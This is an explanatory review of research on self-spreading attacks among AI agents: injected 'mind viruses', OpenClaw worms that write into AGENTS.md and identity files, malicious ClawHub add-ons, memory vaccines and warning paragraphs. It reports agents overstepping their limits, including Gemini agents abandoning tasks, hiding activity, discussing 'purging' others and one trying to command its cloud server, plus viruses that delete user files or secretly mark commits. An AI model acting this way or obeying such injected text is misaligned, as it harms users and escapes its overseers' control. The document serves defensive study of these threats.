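Peigné and colleagues ran the simulation 36 times for each combination of model and defence, using each of 12 malicious instructions three times. With five OpenAI models and five conditions, this came to 900 runs. GPT-4o read every piece of code the agents tried to run and judged whether it would start the explosive reaction. Robustness is the share of runs without an explosion, so a run counts as a success even if several agents spread the attack, as long as the robot never receives the order.

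### Results by model

Peigné and colleagues tested four defences, each applied to all seven agents. Two were safety instructions in the system prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. The other two, called vaccines, were false entries at the start of each agent's memory. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembers refusing a malicious request, and in the active one it also remembers messaging its colleagues to stop the request from spreading. The remembered incidents were unrelated to explosions. One involved a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

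The table shows robustness in per cent, with a margin of one standard error.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 ± 6 | 72.2 ± 8 | 66.7 ± 8 | 94.4 ± 4 | 80.6 ± 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 ± 6 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 94.4 ± 4 | 91.7 ± 5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6 ± 7 | 94.4 ± 4 | 91.7 ± 5 | 77.8 ± 7 | 97.2 ± 3 |
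| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6 ± 7 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 94.4 ± 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 ± 8 | 69.4 ± 8 | 80.6 ± 7 | 50.0 ± 8 | 86.1 ± 6 |
| Average | 76.7 ± 3 | 87.2 ± 2 | 87.8 ± 2 | 83.3 ± 3 | 90.0 ± 2 |

(The margin of zero beside a perfect score is misleading. An attack that works 8 per cent of the time would still fail in all 36 runs about once in 20 tries.)

The averages correspond to 42 explosions with no defence, 30 with the passive vaccine and 18 with the active one, out of 180 runs each. The active vaccine clearly reduced the explosion rate compared with no defence, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 6 to 21 percentage points. Its 6.7-point advantage over the passive vaccine is less certain, with an interval from just below zero to about 14. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent,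 although they reused the same 12 instructions.

The active vaccine did worse than the passive one with three of the five models. Across all five, there were 12 fewer explosions with the active vaccine, but GPT-4o mini alone had 13 fewer. The other four models together had 12 explosions with the passive vaccine and 13 with the active one. The averages therefore make the active vaccine look more widely useful than it was. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently to either vaccine.

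### The cost of caution

Agents that distrust unusual messages may also refuse reasonable requests. To measure this, Peigné and colleagues took the message histories of 30 agents from undefended runs, added each defence in turn, and sent the agents six harmless but unusual requests. (They report 5,400 trials, but the five models in their results account for only 4,500.)

Agents accepted 87.1 per cent of these requests with no defence, 87.5 per cent with the passive vaccine and 87.6 per cent with the active one. No model's acceptance rate fell by more than two points with either vaccine. The margins of error for individual models were 2 to 7 points and appear to be 95 per cent intervals, unlike the single standard errors given for robustness.

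Safety instructions in the system prompt lowered average acceptance much more than planted memories did, to 52.3 per cent in the passive version and 60.7 per cent in the active one. With the August version of GPT-4o, the active instructions and the passive vaccine both prevented every explosion, but the instructions cut acceptance from 91.7 to 16.7 per cent, while the vaccine left it unchanged. The "tax" in the paper's title therefore came almost entirely from the instructions.

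This test measures only whether one agent follows a request. It doesn't show whether the laboratory still finished its research, or whether agents with the active vaccine interrupted each other with false alarms.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured completed work directly, using newer models and different defences. In one test, several agents fixed separate faults in the same software project while a compromised agent tried to plant vulnerabilities. The attack succeeded in 72 per cent of runs without a defence and 64 per cent with a security instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. A monitor that checked every action cut the rate to 12 per cent. It also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 per cent of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. Another defence, in which the main model saw only a separate model's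 summaries of tool results, reduced task completion by 9.2 points. Counting refusals would have exaggerated how much the monitor disrupted harmless work and could have missed the damage from poor summaries.

Caution can also weaken a defensive cascade, because a wary agent may ignore warnings as well as attacks. The model of opinion formation in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate this effect. In its simplest form, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its initial opinion, with weight γ (its stubbornness), and its colleagues' current opinions, with weight 1 − γ.

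Suppose one of seven agents never changes its mind, and the other six start with the opposite opinion and trust all their colleagues equally. The model then implies that the six move

(1 − γ) / (1 + 5γ)

of the way towards the lone agent's opinion. If γ is zero, they adopt it completely. They move 60 per cent of the way if γ is 0.1, and only 14 per cent if it is 0.5. The result is the same whether the lone agent is spreading an attack or a truthful warning.

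Abedini and colleagues therefore propose reducing trust only in agents that seem malicious. Cutting the weight given to an attacker to a tenth (γ = 0.1) would reduce its influence from 60 to 13 per cent, while an honest agent in the same position could still move the group 60 per cent of the way. But the agents first have to work out which colleague is malicious.

### Warnings or greater caution?

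The active vaccine could have worked because agents sent warnings that made their colleagues resist, or because the planted memory itself made each agent less likely to obey the attack.

Peigné and colleagues describe a run in which warnings circulated. The infected agent Edison wrote to Atlas that terrorists were using the laboratory to make toxic gas and that the agents had to neutralise the ingredients immediately. Atlas told Bohr that someone had reported an emergency and asked Bohr to report anything unusual, but didn't pass on the dangerous procedure. Bohr then sent a similar alert to Edison, the agent that had spread the attack. There was no explosion, but Atlas might have prevented one just by ignoring Edison.

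The alert also repeated Edison's false story about toxic gas. Edison's message was written as an emergency warning and told Atlas to notify the whole team. A memory that teaches agents to warn their colleagues could therefore help this kind of attack spread, even if the agents leave out the dangerous part at first.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with email accounts and a shared chat server, while 20 researchers tried to find weaknesses. In one case, an agent warned another about a suspicious request without a planted memory or an instruction to do so, and both became more cautious. This suggests that warnings can influence their recipients, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

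A modest increase in caution would be enough to explain the results from the laboratory. Suppose an attack has to pass through four agents in a row, as it did from Faraday to Deng, and each obeys with the same probability. The explosion rate of 16.7 per cent with the passive vaccine would then mean that each agent obeys 64 per cent of the time, and the rate of 10 per cent with the active vaccine would mean that each obeys 56 per cent of the time. So a drop of eight percentage points in each agent's obedience could account for the whole average difference, even if warnings had no effect.

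The vaccines' wording makes greater caution a plausible explanation. The two planted memories describe different incidents, and the active one also expresses distrust of a colleague. Since an attack reaches most agents through a colleague, this distrust alone could make them harder to infect. The acceptance test rules out a large increase in general suspicion, because GPT-4o mini agents accepted about 91 per cent of harmless requests with either vaccine. But they could have become more cautious about malicious requests in particular.

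Only the active version of the safety instructions told agents to counteract the spread. There were 22 explosions with the active version and 23 with the passive version, so the added instruction made almost no difference on average. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from warnings, because an instruction to resist the spread may produce fewer or less convincing warnings than a remembered example does.

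Warnings could also have helped by taking up time, in which case unrelated messages might have worked just as well. Agents process messages in order, so an alert can delay the malicious instruction behind it, and extra alerts can bring a run to its message limit before an explosion.

### What vaccinating everyone leaves open

Vaccine researchers can separate the protection a vaccine gives directly from the protection people get because others have received it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains how to do this with two populations, one in which some people are vaccinated and one in which nobody is. Comparing unvaccinated people in the two populations gives the indirect effect. Comparing vaccinated people in the first population with unvaccinated people in the second gives the total effect, which includes both kinds of protection.

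In the laboratory, either all seven agents had the vaccine or none did. The experiment can therefore measure the vaccine's total effect on explosions, but not how much an unvaccinated agent benefits from having vaccinated colleagues.

The experiment is also weak evidence about a race between an attack and a defence. Every agent has the planted memory beforehand, and that memory doesn't spread. The agents' warnings can spread, but only to colleagues that already have the same memory, so the results don't show whether a warning would protect an unprepared agent or persuade an infected one to stop. The attack has no head start either, because the first agent it reaches may already recognise it and raise the alarm. With only seven agents, anything that spreads from one agent reaches the rest in fewer than three doublings, which is too few to measure growth rates reliably.

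### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would describe the same incident in both vaccines, with the same degree of distrust, and change only whether the agent warns its colleagues. The program would then handle warnings in one of three ways:

- It delivers them normally.
- It replaces each one with a neutral message of the same length.
- It holds them back without replacing them.

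If delivering the warnings normally prevents more explosions than sending neutral messages, their content matters. If neutral messages prevent more explosions than holding the warnings back, the extra traffic matters. If the active vaccine still beats the passive one when the program holds back every warning, the memory itself must have made agents more cautious.

Each condition would need about 400 independent runs, compared with 180 in the original experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the two vaccines' averages. Starting with GPT-4o mini would take fewer runs, because its 36-point gain could be detected with about 22 per condition. Measuring how much each of several causes contributed to that gain would take more.

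Researchers could then vaccinate only some agents, chosen at random, and vary the number from group to group. If unvaccinated agents became infected less often in groups with more vaccinated colleagues, the vaccine would have an indirect effect. Blocking warnings in half of the groups would show how much of that effect came from warnings and how much from vaccinated agents not passing on the attack. Researchers would have to measure infections in each agent rather than explosions, because explosions depend heavily on Deng.

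An experiment on the race between defensive content and attacks should start without any vaccine. Halloran describes a trial from the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa that suggests a design. When researchers confirmed a case, they listed the patient's contacts and their contacts as a group, then vaccinated some groups at once and others after 21 days. From the tenth day on, there were no cases among the people vaccinated at once and 16 in the groups that had to wait.

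Researchers could let an attack spread through a larger population of agents and send a warning to the infected agents' contacts either immediately or after a set number of messages. They would record how many recipients resisted the attack, how many infected ones stopped acting on it, and how many passed the warning on. They would use those counts to calculate the warning's conversion rate and growth rate, and compare release times to see how much sending the warning earlier helped.

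## Mind viruses and the agents that cured their attackers

A warned agent can sometimes cure the agent that tries to infect it. Papadopoulos and colleagues reported this in August 2026 in their study of mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that agents adopt and then persuade others to adopt. A one-paragraph warning made agents almost immune, and some of the warned agents talked their attackers into removing the infection from their own files. In Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, by contrast, no warned agent met an unprepared one. But Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't follow the cured agents, so their results don't show whether those agents would have cured others.

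### Six coding agents

The study uses two settings. In one, five healthy agents and an infected one belong to the same software project. The healthy agents take tasks from a queue, work in a shared workspace and can send each other private messages. The infected agent can only send messages, and its system prompt gives it an idea and the drive to spread it. Each agent has 30 turns.

Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were world domination by one country and the supremacy of AI over people. To find wording that spread well, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the infected agent's prompt over about nine generations and kept the versions that the other agents adopted most.

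At the end, the program notifies each healthy agent that its context is about to disappear and gives it one more turn to write in its memory file. Another language model then scores the file from 0 to 3. An agent counts as infected only if its file scores 3, which means the file contains a clear argument for the idea. This strict test can miss agents that act on an idea without writing it down. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 saved nothing about AI welfare, apparently because it used its memory poorly.

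The harmless ideas spread in nearly every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents dropped their coding tasks and wrote scripts to keep their new belief in the workspace. They also often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 runs, an agent tried to send a command to the server that manages its cloud machine.

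The spread of infection depended heavily on the shape of the network. When the infected agent could write to all five others, it did much of the infecting itself. When it could write to only one, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents became infected. An idea's success among six fully connected agents is therefore weak evidence of whether it could spread through a large population.

### A chain of short meetings

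The other setting tests this by pairing an infected agent with a healthy one for a private conversation of ten turns each. If the healthy agent becomes infected, the program wipes its context and pairs it with new healthy agents, repeating the process with each newly infected agent. Only files survive from one meeting to the next, so to keep spreading, a virus must cause the agent to write it down and then bring it up again.

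Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested viruses that make agents take specific actions. One virus had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and others had them secretly mark every file they committed to a code repository, delete files from the user's home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. After some searching, they found versions of these four that spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, at rates that stayed fairly constant from meeting to meeting. A virus meant to steal secrets never spread on Haiku.

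How well an infected agent spread these viruses depended on where it had stored them. The program loads the identity file, SOUL.md, every time it starts, but an agent has to open an ordinary file to see its contents. The table shows the percentage of meetings that ended in each outcome.

| Where the virus was stored | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Infected agent failed to spread it | Next agent resisted |
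|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by the researchers | – | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Identity file, after catching the virus | 88 | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Ordinary file, after catching the virus | 12 | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Most of the gap between 55 and 17 per cent comes from agents that never passed the virus on properly, often because they overlooked or ignored the instructions in the file. Without the meetings where this happened, the success rates are 71 and 55 per cent.

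An infection tends to spread once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, so a virus needs about two meetings per agent if it is in the identity file and about six if it is in an ordinary file. An owner could therefore roughly triple the number of meetings a virus needs by making the identity file read-only, at least until attackers found wording that worked better from ordinary files. Similarly, a cure that an agent saves in an ordinary file may protect no other agents, because the agent may never mention it.

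These estimates come from agents that had little else to do. Agents with coding tasks spread the viruses less, mainly because infected agents got absorbed in leftover project files and forgot about the virus. Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect. A colourful personality did not protect agents, and one playing a pirate accepted the virus in pirate language. When the program described the contact as part of a social network, agents trusted it less and infections fell sharply.

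Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a virus had to spread through public posts. No purely conversational virus succeeded. Unrelated posts competed with these viruses, and the first infected agents reposted them in such a weakened form that they went no further. A hybrid virus did moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash, but only because it included ordinary malware that overwrote the agent's identity file. A search of real Moltbook posts turned up no clear case of sustained spread between agents.

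### Models that refuse to copy anything

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers planted a virus in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. Newer or more capable models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was infected about as easily as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

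Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to any self-copying text, regardless of what else it did. In one conversation, Gemini told its partner that a mechanism for spreading instructions would be unsafe even if the current instructions were harmless. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried and failed to find harmless viruses that Sonnet would pass on.

### One paragraph of warning

The warning that made other agents nearly immune was a short paragraph at the end of the identity file. It said that many agents had caught self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent was one of them. It told the agent to refuse these requests and help stop the spread. The researchers used a model's first draft of the warning unchanged, and it stopped all four action viruses.

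They then searched for viruses that could get past the warning, using Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the viruses could read the full conversations, including the warning, and adapt to it. In 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no virus spread beyond one agent. The best version of the cryptocurrency virus infected that one agent about 5 per cent of the time. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on.

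A plausible reason is that every successful virus in the study relied on prominent instructions telling agents to spread it, and the warning tells agents to look for such instructions. Without them, agents soon stopped passing the virus on, so an attacker who hides them to get past the warning also makes the virus less contagious.

The search didn't start from known methods of making models ignore their instructions, so a stronger attack was possible. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that one of those methods might work.

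### Curing an attacker by talking to it

When refusing an infected agent that approached it, a warned agent sometimes also explained that the other agent's identity file contained a self-copying protocol and persuaded it to rewrite the file. In one example, the former attacker replaced the virus with a note that described the tricks it had used, named the agent that caught it, and set some rules for the future, such as not blindly following instructions in its own files.

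Papadopoulos and colleagues write that this happened "in many cases", but give no rate. The warning had told agents to help stop the spread, so the cures were not entirely spontaneous.

The chain also couldn't show whether a cured agent would cure a third one, because only newly infected agents go on to the next meeting. When a warned agent cures its attacker, both drop out of the experiment.

A simple model shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose agents meet at random, a share *w* of them start with the warning, and infected agents recover only if a warned agent cures them. Let *p* be the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy, unwarned one in a meeting, and *q* the chance that a warned agent cures an infected one. An infected agent infects an average of (1 − *w*)*p*/(*wq*) others before someone cures it. The attack therefore can't take off if

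*w* > *p* / (*p* + *q*).

The table above implies that *p* is about 0.5 on average. If *q* is also 0.5, half of the agents need the warning in advance. If *q* is only 0.1, 83 per cent of them need it.

Now suppose only 30 per cent have the warning, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, and the attack starts from very few agents in a large population. What happens next depends on what cured agents do:

- If they become immune but cure nobody, 61 per cent of all agents are infected at some point.
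- If they also cure any infected agent they meet, the figure falls to 40 per cent.
- If warned and cured agents also warn healthy agents, and half of these warnings work, each agent infected at the start leads to only about 1.2 further infections in total.

So the largest gain comes from agents that warn others without first being attacked. The experiment shows that warned agents respond to an attack, but it doesn't show that they will warn uninfected agents unprompted.

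### Why a conversation may travel further than a copy

A defender could write a cure that tells each agent to copy it to others, as the viruses do. Nobody has offered such a cure to the models that refuse self-copying text, but they would probably refuse it too, since they objected even to harmless copies. The warning paragraph also tells agents to reject any request to do something and pass it on, so agents that a defender had already warned would probably reject the cure.

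Agents may be less resistant to a warning given in ordinary conversation. In the coding project, concern for AI welfare spread through discussion even among models that rejected AI supremacy. One of the models tested there was Sonnet 4.6, which refused all self-copying text in the chain. Sonnet also warned other agents without being told to. This suggests that even a very cautious model might accept a warning from a fellow agent and repeat it in its own words. That is an inference from separate experiments, and no one has measured how far such a warning would spread.

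A warning with no request to pass it on may die out, as the viruses did when their instructions to spread were too weak. But a virus spreads only if its host remembers it and brings it up in an unrelated conversation, which hosts that stored it in ordinary files mostly failed to do. A warned agent can wait until another agent tries to pass it the virus, which gives it a chance to cure the attacker. This doesn't protect healthy agents that the virus reaches first.

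Attackers could also use the conversational method, by describing an agent's genuine warning as the infection. An agent that readily gives up its beliefs when a stranger explains that they are harmful would be easy to cure, but attackers could also easily persuade it to drop the beliefs that protect it.

### What retelling does to a message

When the agents in the chain passed on an ideology in their own words, its content often changed while the infection kept spreading. A message about American dominance turned into one about the Linux computers the agents were running on. A call for AI rights lost its argument about rights and became a promise that each agent would treat the next one as real. In other cases, the idea merged with the helpful personality in the default identity file.

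Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this drift by asking infected agents questions designed to reveal the original ideology, such as how to answer a friend who thinks one country is superior. For some viruses, the ideology score fell from meeting to meeting but the infection rate did not. Agents tended to change a message into a form they were more likely to accept, while keeping the instruction to pass it on. Most of the versions that stayed intact over long chains required agents to copy at least part of the text exactly.

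A warning would probably also change as agents retold it. For example, the cured attacker's note, as published, includes advice to distrust the agent's own files but not the original warning's request to help stop the spread. An agent with that note might stay immune without warning others. The note also includes advice to consult other agents when unsure, which could give an attacker a new way to exploit the agent.

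Even a small loss at each step compounds. A cascade that starts from one agent and doubles at each step needs about ten steps to reach 1,000 agents. If each retelling keeps the essential advice nine times out of ten, only about 35 per cent of the messages at the tenth step still contain it. Some of the rest may be harmless advice to be careful, but others could accuse the wrong agent or tell colleagues to delete a useful file.

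Exact copying would prevent this and keep any digital signature valid, but the most cautious models refuse to do it. As a compromise, agents could describe the danger in their own words and refer to a signed notice that each recipient can look up. Only the reference would then have to stay intact as agents pass the warning on. Owners would need to tell their agents in advance where genuine notices appear, or attackers could send the agents to a false one.

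### OpenAI trains models against self-copying text

The mind viruses in the chain contained explicit requests for agents to spread them. The self-copying injections that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 were often better disguised. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI found them that June while using GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI says GPT-Red works like a human tester: it sends a prompt, observes how the target model responds and tries again. For this search, OpenAI added the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

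In the email and file cases, the attacker and target models were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. In a more elaborate attack on the workplace chat service Slack, both were GPT-5.5. A series of messages that looked relevant to the user's task gradually led the target agent away from it, until the agent sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. Cross describes another case in which a false note about an agent's earlier work led it to remove a security scan from a software build.

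Such disguises could get past the warning paragraph. An agent that has learned to distrust ideas that ask it to recruit others might still agree to quote a whole email so that a scheduling system can index it. Quoting also copies the injection exactly, so the injection doesn't drift. The attack would still have to work on whoever received it.

OpenAI has responded by adding self-copying to the attack goals it will use to train future models, which it expects to make them more resistant. Earlier training of this kind seems to have helped. OpenAI reports a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. If training cut the chance of infection per contact from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, a virus would need 12 contacts per infected agent to keep spreading, instead of two. Because the protection is part of the model, agents would have it from the start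 and could not lose it by losing a file. But the same training may also make models reject a self-copying cure.

### Values that spread through an AI's own memory

Harmful ideas might also spread without an outside attacker. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a May 2025 essay by Alex Mallen for the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers many copies of one AI that share a long-term memory. A copy might occasionally adopt a value its developer would not approve of and leave a note to pass it on to later copies. A value that motivates an AI to influence its successors is especially likely to survive this way. Safety tests before release could miss the problem because it would develop only after months of use.

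Mallen points out that the developer has an advantage, since the AI was mostly well behaved to begin with and the developer can always return it to that state. The essay proposes several precautions:

- The developer can ask the AI to look for suspicious notes in its memory, though an AI that already agrees with a note may not report it.
- It can repeat its safety tests during use.
- It can divide the memory into independent parts, or delete it from time to time.
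- It can have a copy of the AI without access to the shared memory monitor the others, though this copy may miss problems because it lacks their context.

In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of the essay, one reader doubted that memories would often turn an AI against its developer. The reader argued that training changes the model itself and selects much more strongly than the survival of notes in a memory does, so a model that comes out of training without goals opposed to its developer is unlikely to pick them up from text. The reader did not think anyone could find text that would do this to the models of the time, even by searching for it. Mallen replied that an AI in use has more reason to think about the long term, because its work continues to matter after each task ends.

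The mind virus experiments partly support both sides. A deliberate search found text that turned Gemini 3 Flash agents towards AI supremacy and made some of them hide what they were doing. But the same kind of search never succeeded with Haiku 4.5, and nobody has shown that such text would arise and spread without a search.

Deleting memories would work against either kind of infection, but only if the developer reaches most of the infected agents at about the same time. Otherwise, as Papadopoulos and colleagues note, those still infected can reinfect the others. Deletion also removes any warnings the agents have saved. The monitor without shared memory could help, because infected notes can't reach it through that route. If it could also talk to the agents it watches, it would be a natural place to start a cure by conversation.

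## Moltbook and OpenClaw: warnings and attacks in a public agent population

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had far more agents than any of the mind virus experiments. Agents there have posted self-copying instructions, and other agents have objected to risky posts. But a search of the posts found no attack that kept spreading from agent to agent, and there is no proof that a warning did either. The best evidence that agents repeat each other's warnings unprompted comes from a private network at Microsoft.

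### An instruction file that agents keep fetching

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the framework that the mind virus experiments imitated. It runs continuously on the owner's machine, connects to messaging services, and can edit files and run commands. *AgentWorm* reports more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Owners can extend their agents with add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish in a registry called ClawHub.

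A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an agent joins Moltbook by installing an add-on that tells it to download a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. The agent then reads the feed and may comment or post. Whoever controls this file could use it to send a warning or an attack to every agent that follows the routine.

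### How many accounts were autonomous?

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days, and some appeared to found a religion or declare humanity obsolete. The security firm Wiz then discovered that the site had left its database open. The data showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

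Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify autonomous accounts by their timing. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an agent that a person prompts will post irregularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3 per cent of accounts, which Li classed as autonomous, and above 1 for 54.8 per cent, which Li classed as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

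*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that irregular timing does not prove human authorship. An agent may wake early to answer a mention, miss a turn because its owner's laptop is off, or wake on time and decide not to post. The last case alone could distort the results considerably. If an agent posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its ratio is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes.

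Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among its 20 intervals, gets a ratio of about 1.45. Unless Li's calculation left out the shutdown, such an agent would count as human-influenced. The true share of autonomous accounts is therefore probably higher than 15.3 per cent. However, regular timing doesn't prove autonomy, since a person can write a script that posts on schedule.

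The dispute matters little for attacks. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a malicious post is dangerous to the agents that read it whether a person or an agent wrote it. The dispute matters more for warnings, because a warning that a person told an agent to post is not evidence that agents warn each other unprompted.

### Self-spreading posts that went no further than one step

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to March 18, 2026 for anything resembling a mind virus. They first removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which accounted for half of the 1.4 million posts. They then selected about 35,000 posts with suspicious phrases, such as "repost this", and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify them. About 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, were attempts to spread something. To see whether any had succeeded, the researchers looked for other posts with the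 same links, unusual names or ten-word passages, or with a similar meaning.

In nearly every case, one account or a handful of accounts wrote most of the matching posts. The most prominent attempt was an invitation to post in a community called m/askmoltys, with instructions to copy the whole invitation into all future posts and save that rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted in sync wrote most of the copies. A few other agents complied, but the copies stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The agents that complied had not recruited enough others to keep the attack going, so its *R*₀ was below 1.

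Crustafarianism, the agents' supposed religion, continued for a little while after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's identity file, but agents other than the promoter wrote fewer than ten posts containing the command. People who had read about Crustafarianism elsewhere may also have contributed to the religion's spread.

The search covered only public posts with fairly open requests to spread something. It would have missed an attack that travelled by private message or disguised its self-copying instructions.

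Attackers on Moltbook could also reach many agents by posting in bulk, without needing other agents to pass their posts on. 10a Labs classed 18.28 per cent of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were insulting or manipulative, but 3,378 posts, or 1.48 per cent of the total, contained explicit attacks or scams, such as attempts to steal passwords. Two spam campaigns posted in bursts of up to about 5,000 posts a minute.

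### Malicious add-ons in ClawHub

Attackers had more success with ClawHub, where owners and agents install the malicious content themselves. In early 2026, publishing an add-on required little more than a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a first audit by Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 add-ons (12 per cent) were malicious. Koi disclosed the campaign on February 1. By February 5, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to 12 accounts. The add-ons stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

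Most of these attacks don't spread from agent to agent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons and found that 86 per cent worked by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The number of victims therefore grows with downloads rather than with each new infection. However, at least two add-ons rewrote the agent's goals to include spreading the add-on.

Registries remove malicious add-ons once someone reports them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 across several registries, and all of them disappeared after the researchers notified the platforms. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which has the best data on ClawHub, confirmed 627 malicious add-ons among the 66,157 that the registry held on April 20. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there, all labeled malicious or suspicious.

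Finding malicious add-ons is harder than removing them. *MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously unreported ones in three registries, including ClawHub, that already ran security checks. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub add-ons and found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of them. In a reply printed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), ClawHub said it scans add-ons automatically and blocks downloads of malicious ones. But attackers can republish the same add-on under a new name, as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) observed. Removing an add-on from the registry also doesn't delete copies that agents have already installed.

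### Worms on OpenClaw in the laboratory

The AgentWorm attack, first called ClawWorm, shows what could happen if add-ons and messages did spread from agent to agent. In *AgentWorm*, an infected OpenClaw agent tries to get its instructions into another agent's AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that the program loads at every start. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the instructions entered the file, ran after a restart and went out to another agent. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 per cent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5.

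The table compares the three routes tested. The success rates cover all five models, but the chain lengths are for MiniMax-M2.5, in tests that ended after five steps.

| Route | Success rate | Average chain |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-on | 82% | 4.8 steps |
| Text in a message | 55% | 3.0 steps |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 steps |

Chains through messages were the shortest because each agent reworded the text and made the instructions vaguer, whereas add-ons and web pages stayed the same.

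The researchers used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents that each have contact with five others per round. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each round, the infected share of the population would level off at 37 to 58 per cent, depending on the model. By the same equations, owners would have to clean about 76 per cent of infected agents per round to end an outbreak of an attack with the average success rate.

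Five effective contacts per round is a generous assumption for Moltbook, where *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 65.6 per cent of posts received no comments. In the laboratory, the infected agent also had up to three attempts to persuade each listener, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. These differences may explain much of the gap between the 63 per cent success rate in the laboratory and the failure to spread beyond one step on Moltbook.

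Written warnings helped less than they did against mind viruses. With four of the models, attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time without a warning and 37 per cent of the time with the strictest warning the researchers found in public OpenClaw templates. That warning told agents never to change their own configuration files at the request of a message, web page or add-on. When the attack got into the same file as the warning, the model tended to treat both as equally authoritative and follow the more specific instructions.

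Blocking commands stopped the harmful ones from running, but the agent still passed on the attack in 70 per cent of trials. Only a sandbox that discards an agent's file changes at the end of each session cut infections to zero. OpenClaw already includes this option, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had it switched on. Owners who publish their settings may not be typical, though.

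*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) tested a worm on three agent frameworks, left unnamed while their developers worked on fixes. The worm travelled three steps both within each framework and between them, with no human action after the first message. Its speed depended mainly on how often the agents' heartbeats woke them.

Zha and Wang's proposed defence tracks everything that outside text may have influenced. Once an agent has read such text, the defence stops it from sending messages to other agents or writing to files that it will later load. While the agent still has the power to do harm, the defence also stops it from reloading any file that outside text may have influenced. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle if this tracking has no gaps, and in tests on one framework the defence blocked every attack. But the rule also applies to warnings, so an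 agent that had read one on Moltbook could not pass it on unless some process outside the model cleared it first.

### What a corrective reply shows

Agents on Moltbook object to some posts. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as containing instructions to act if it included words such as "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. (The closeness of this figure to 10a Labs' figure for harmful posts is a coincidence.) They classed a comment as corrective if it contained phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Corrective comments made up a larger share of replies to posts with instructions than of replies to other posts.

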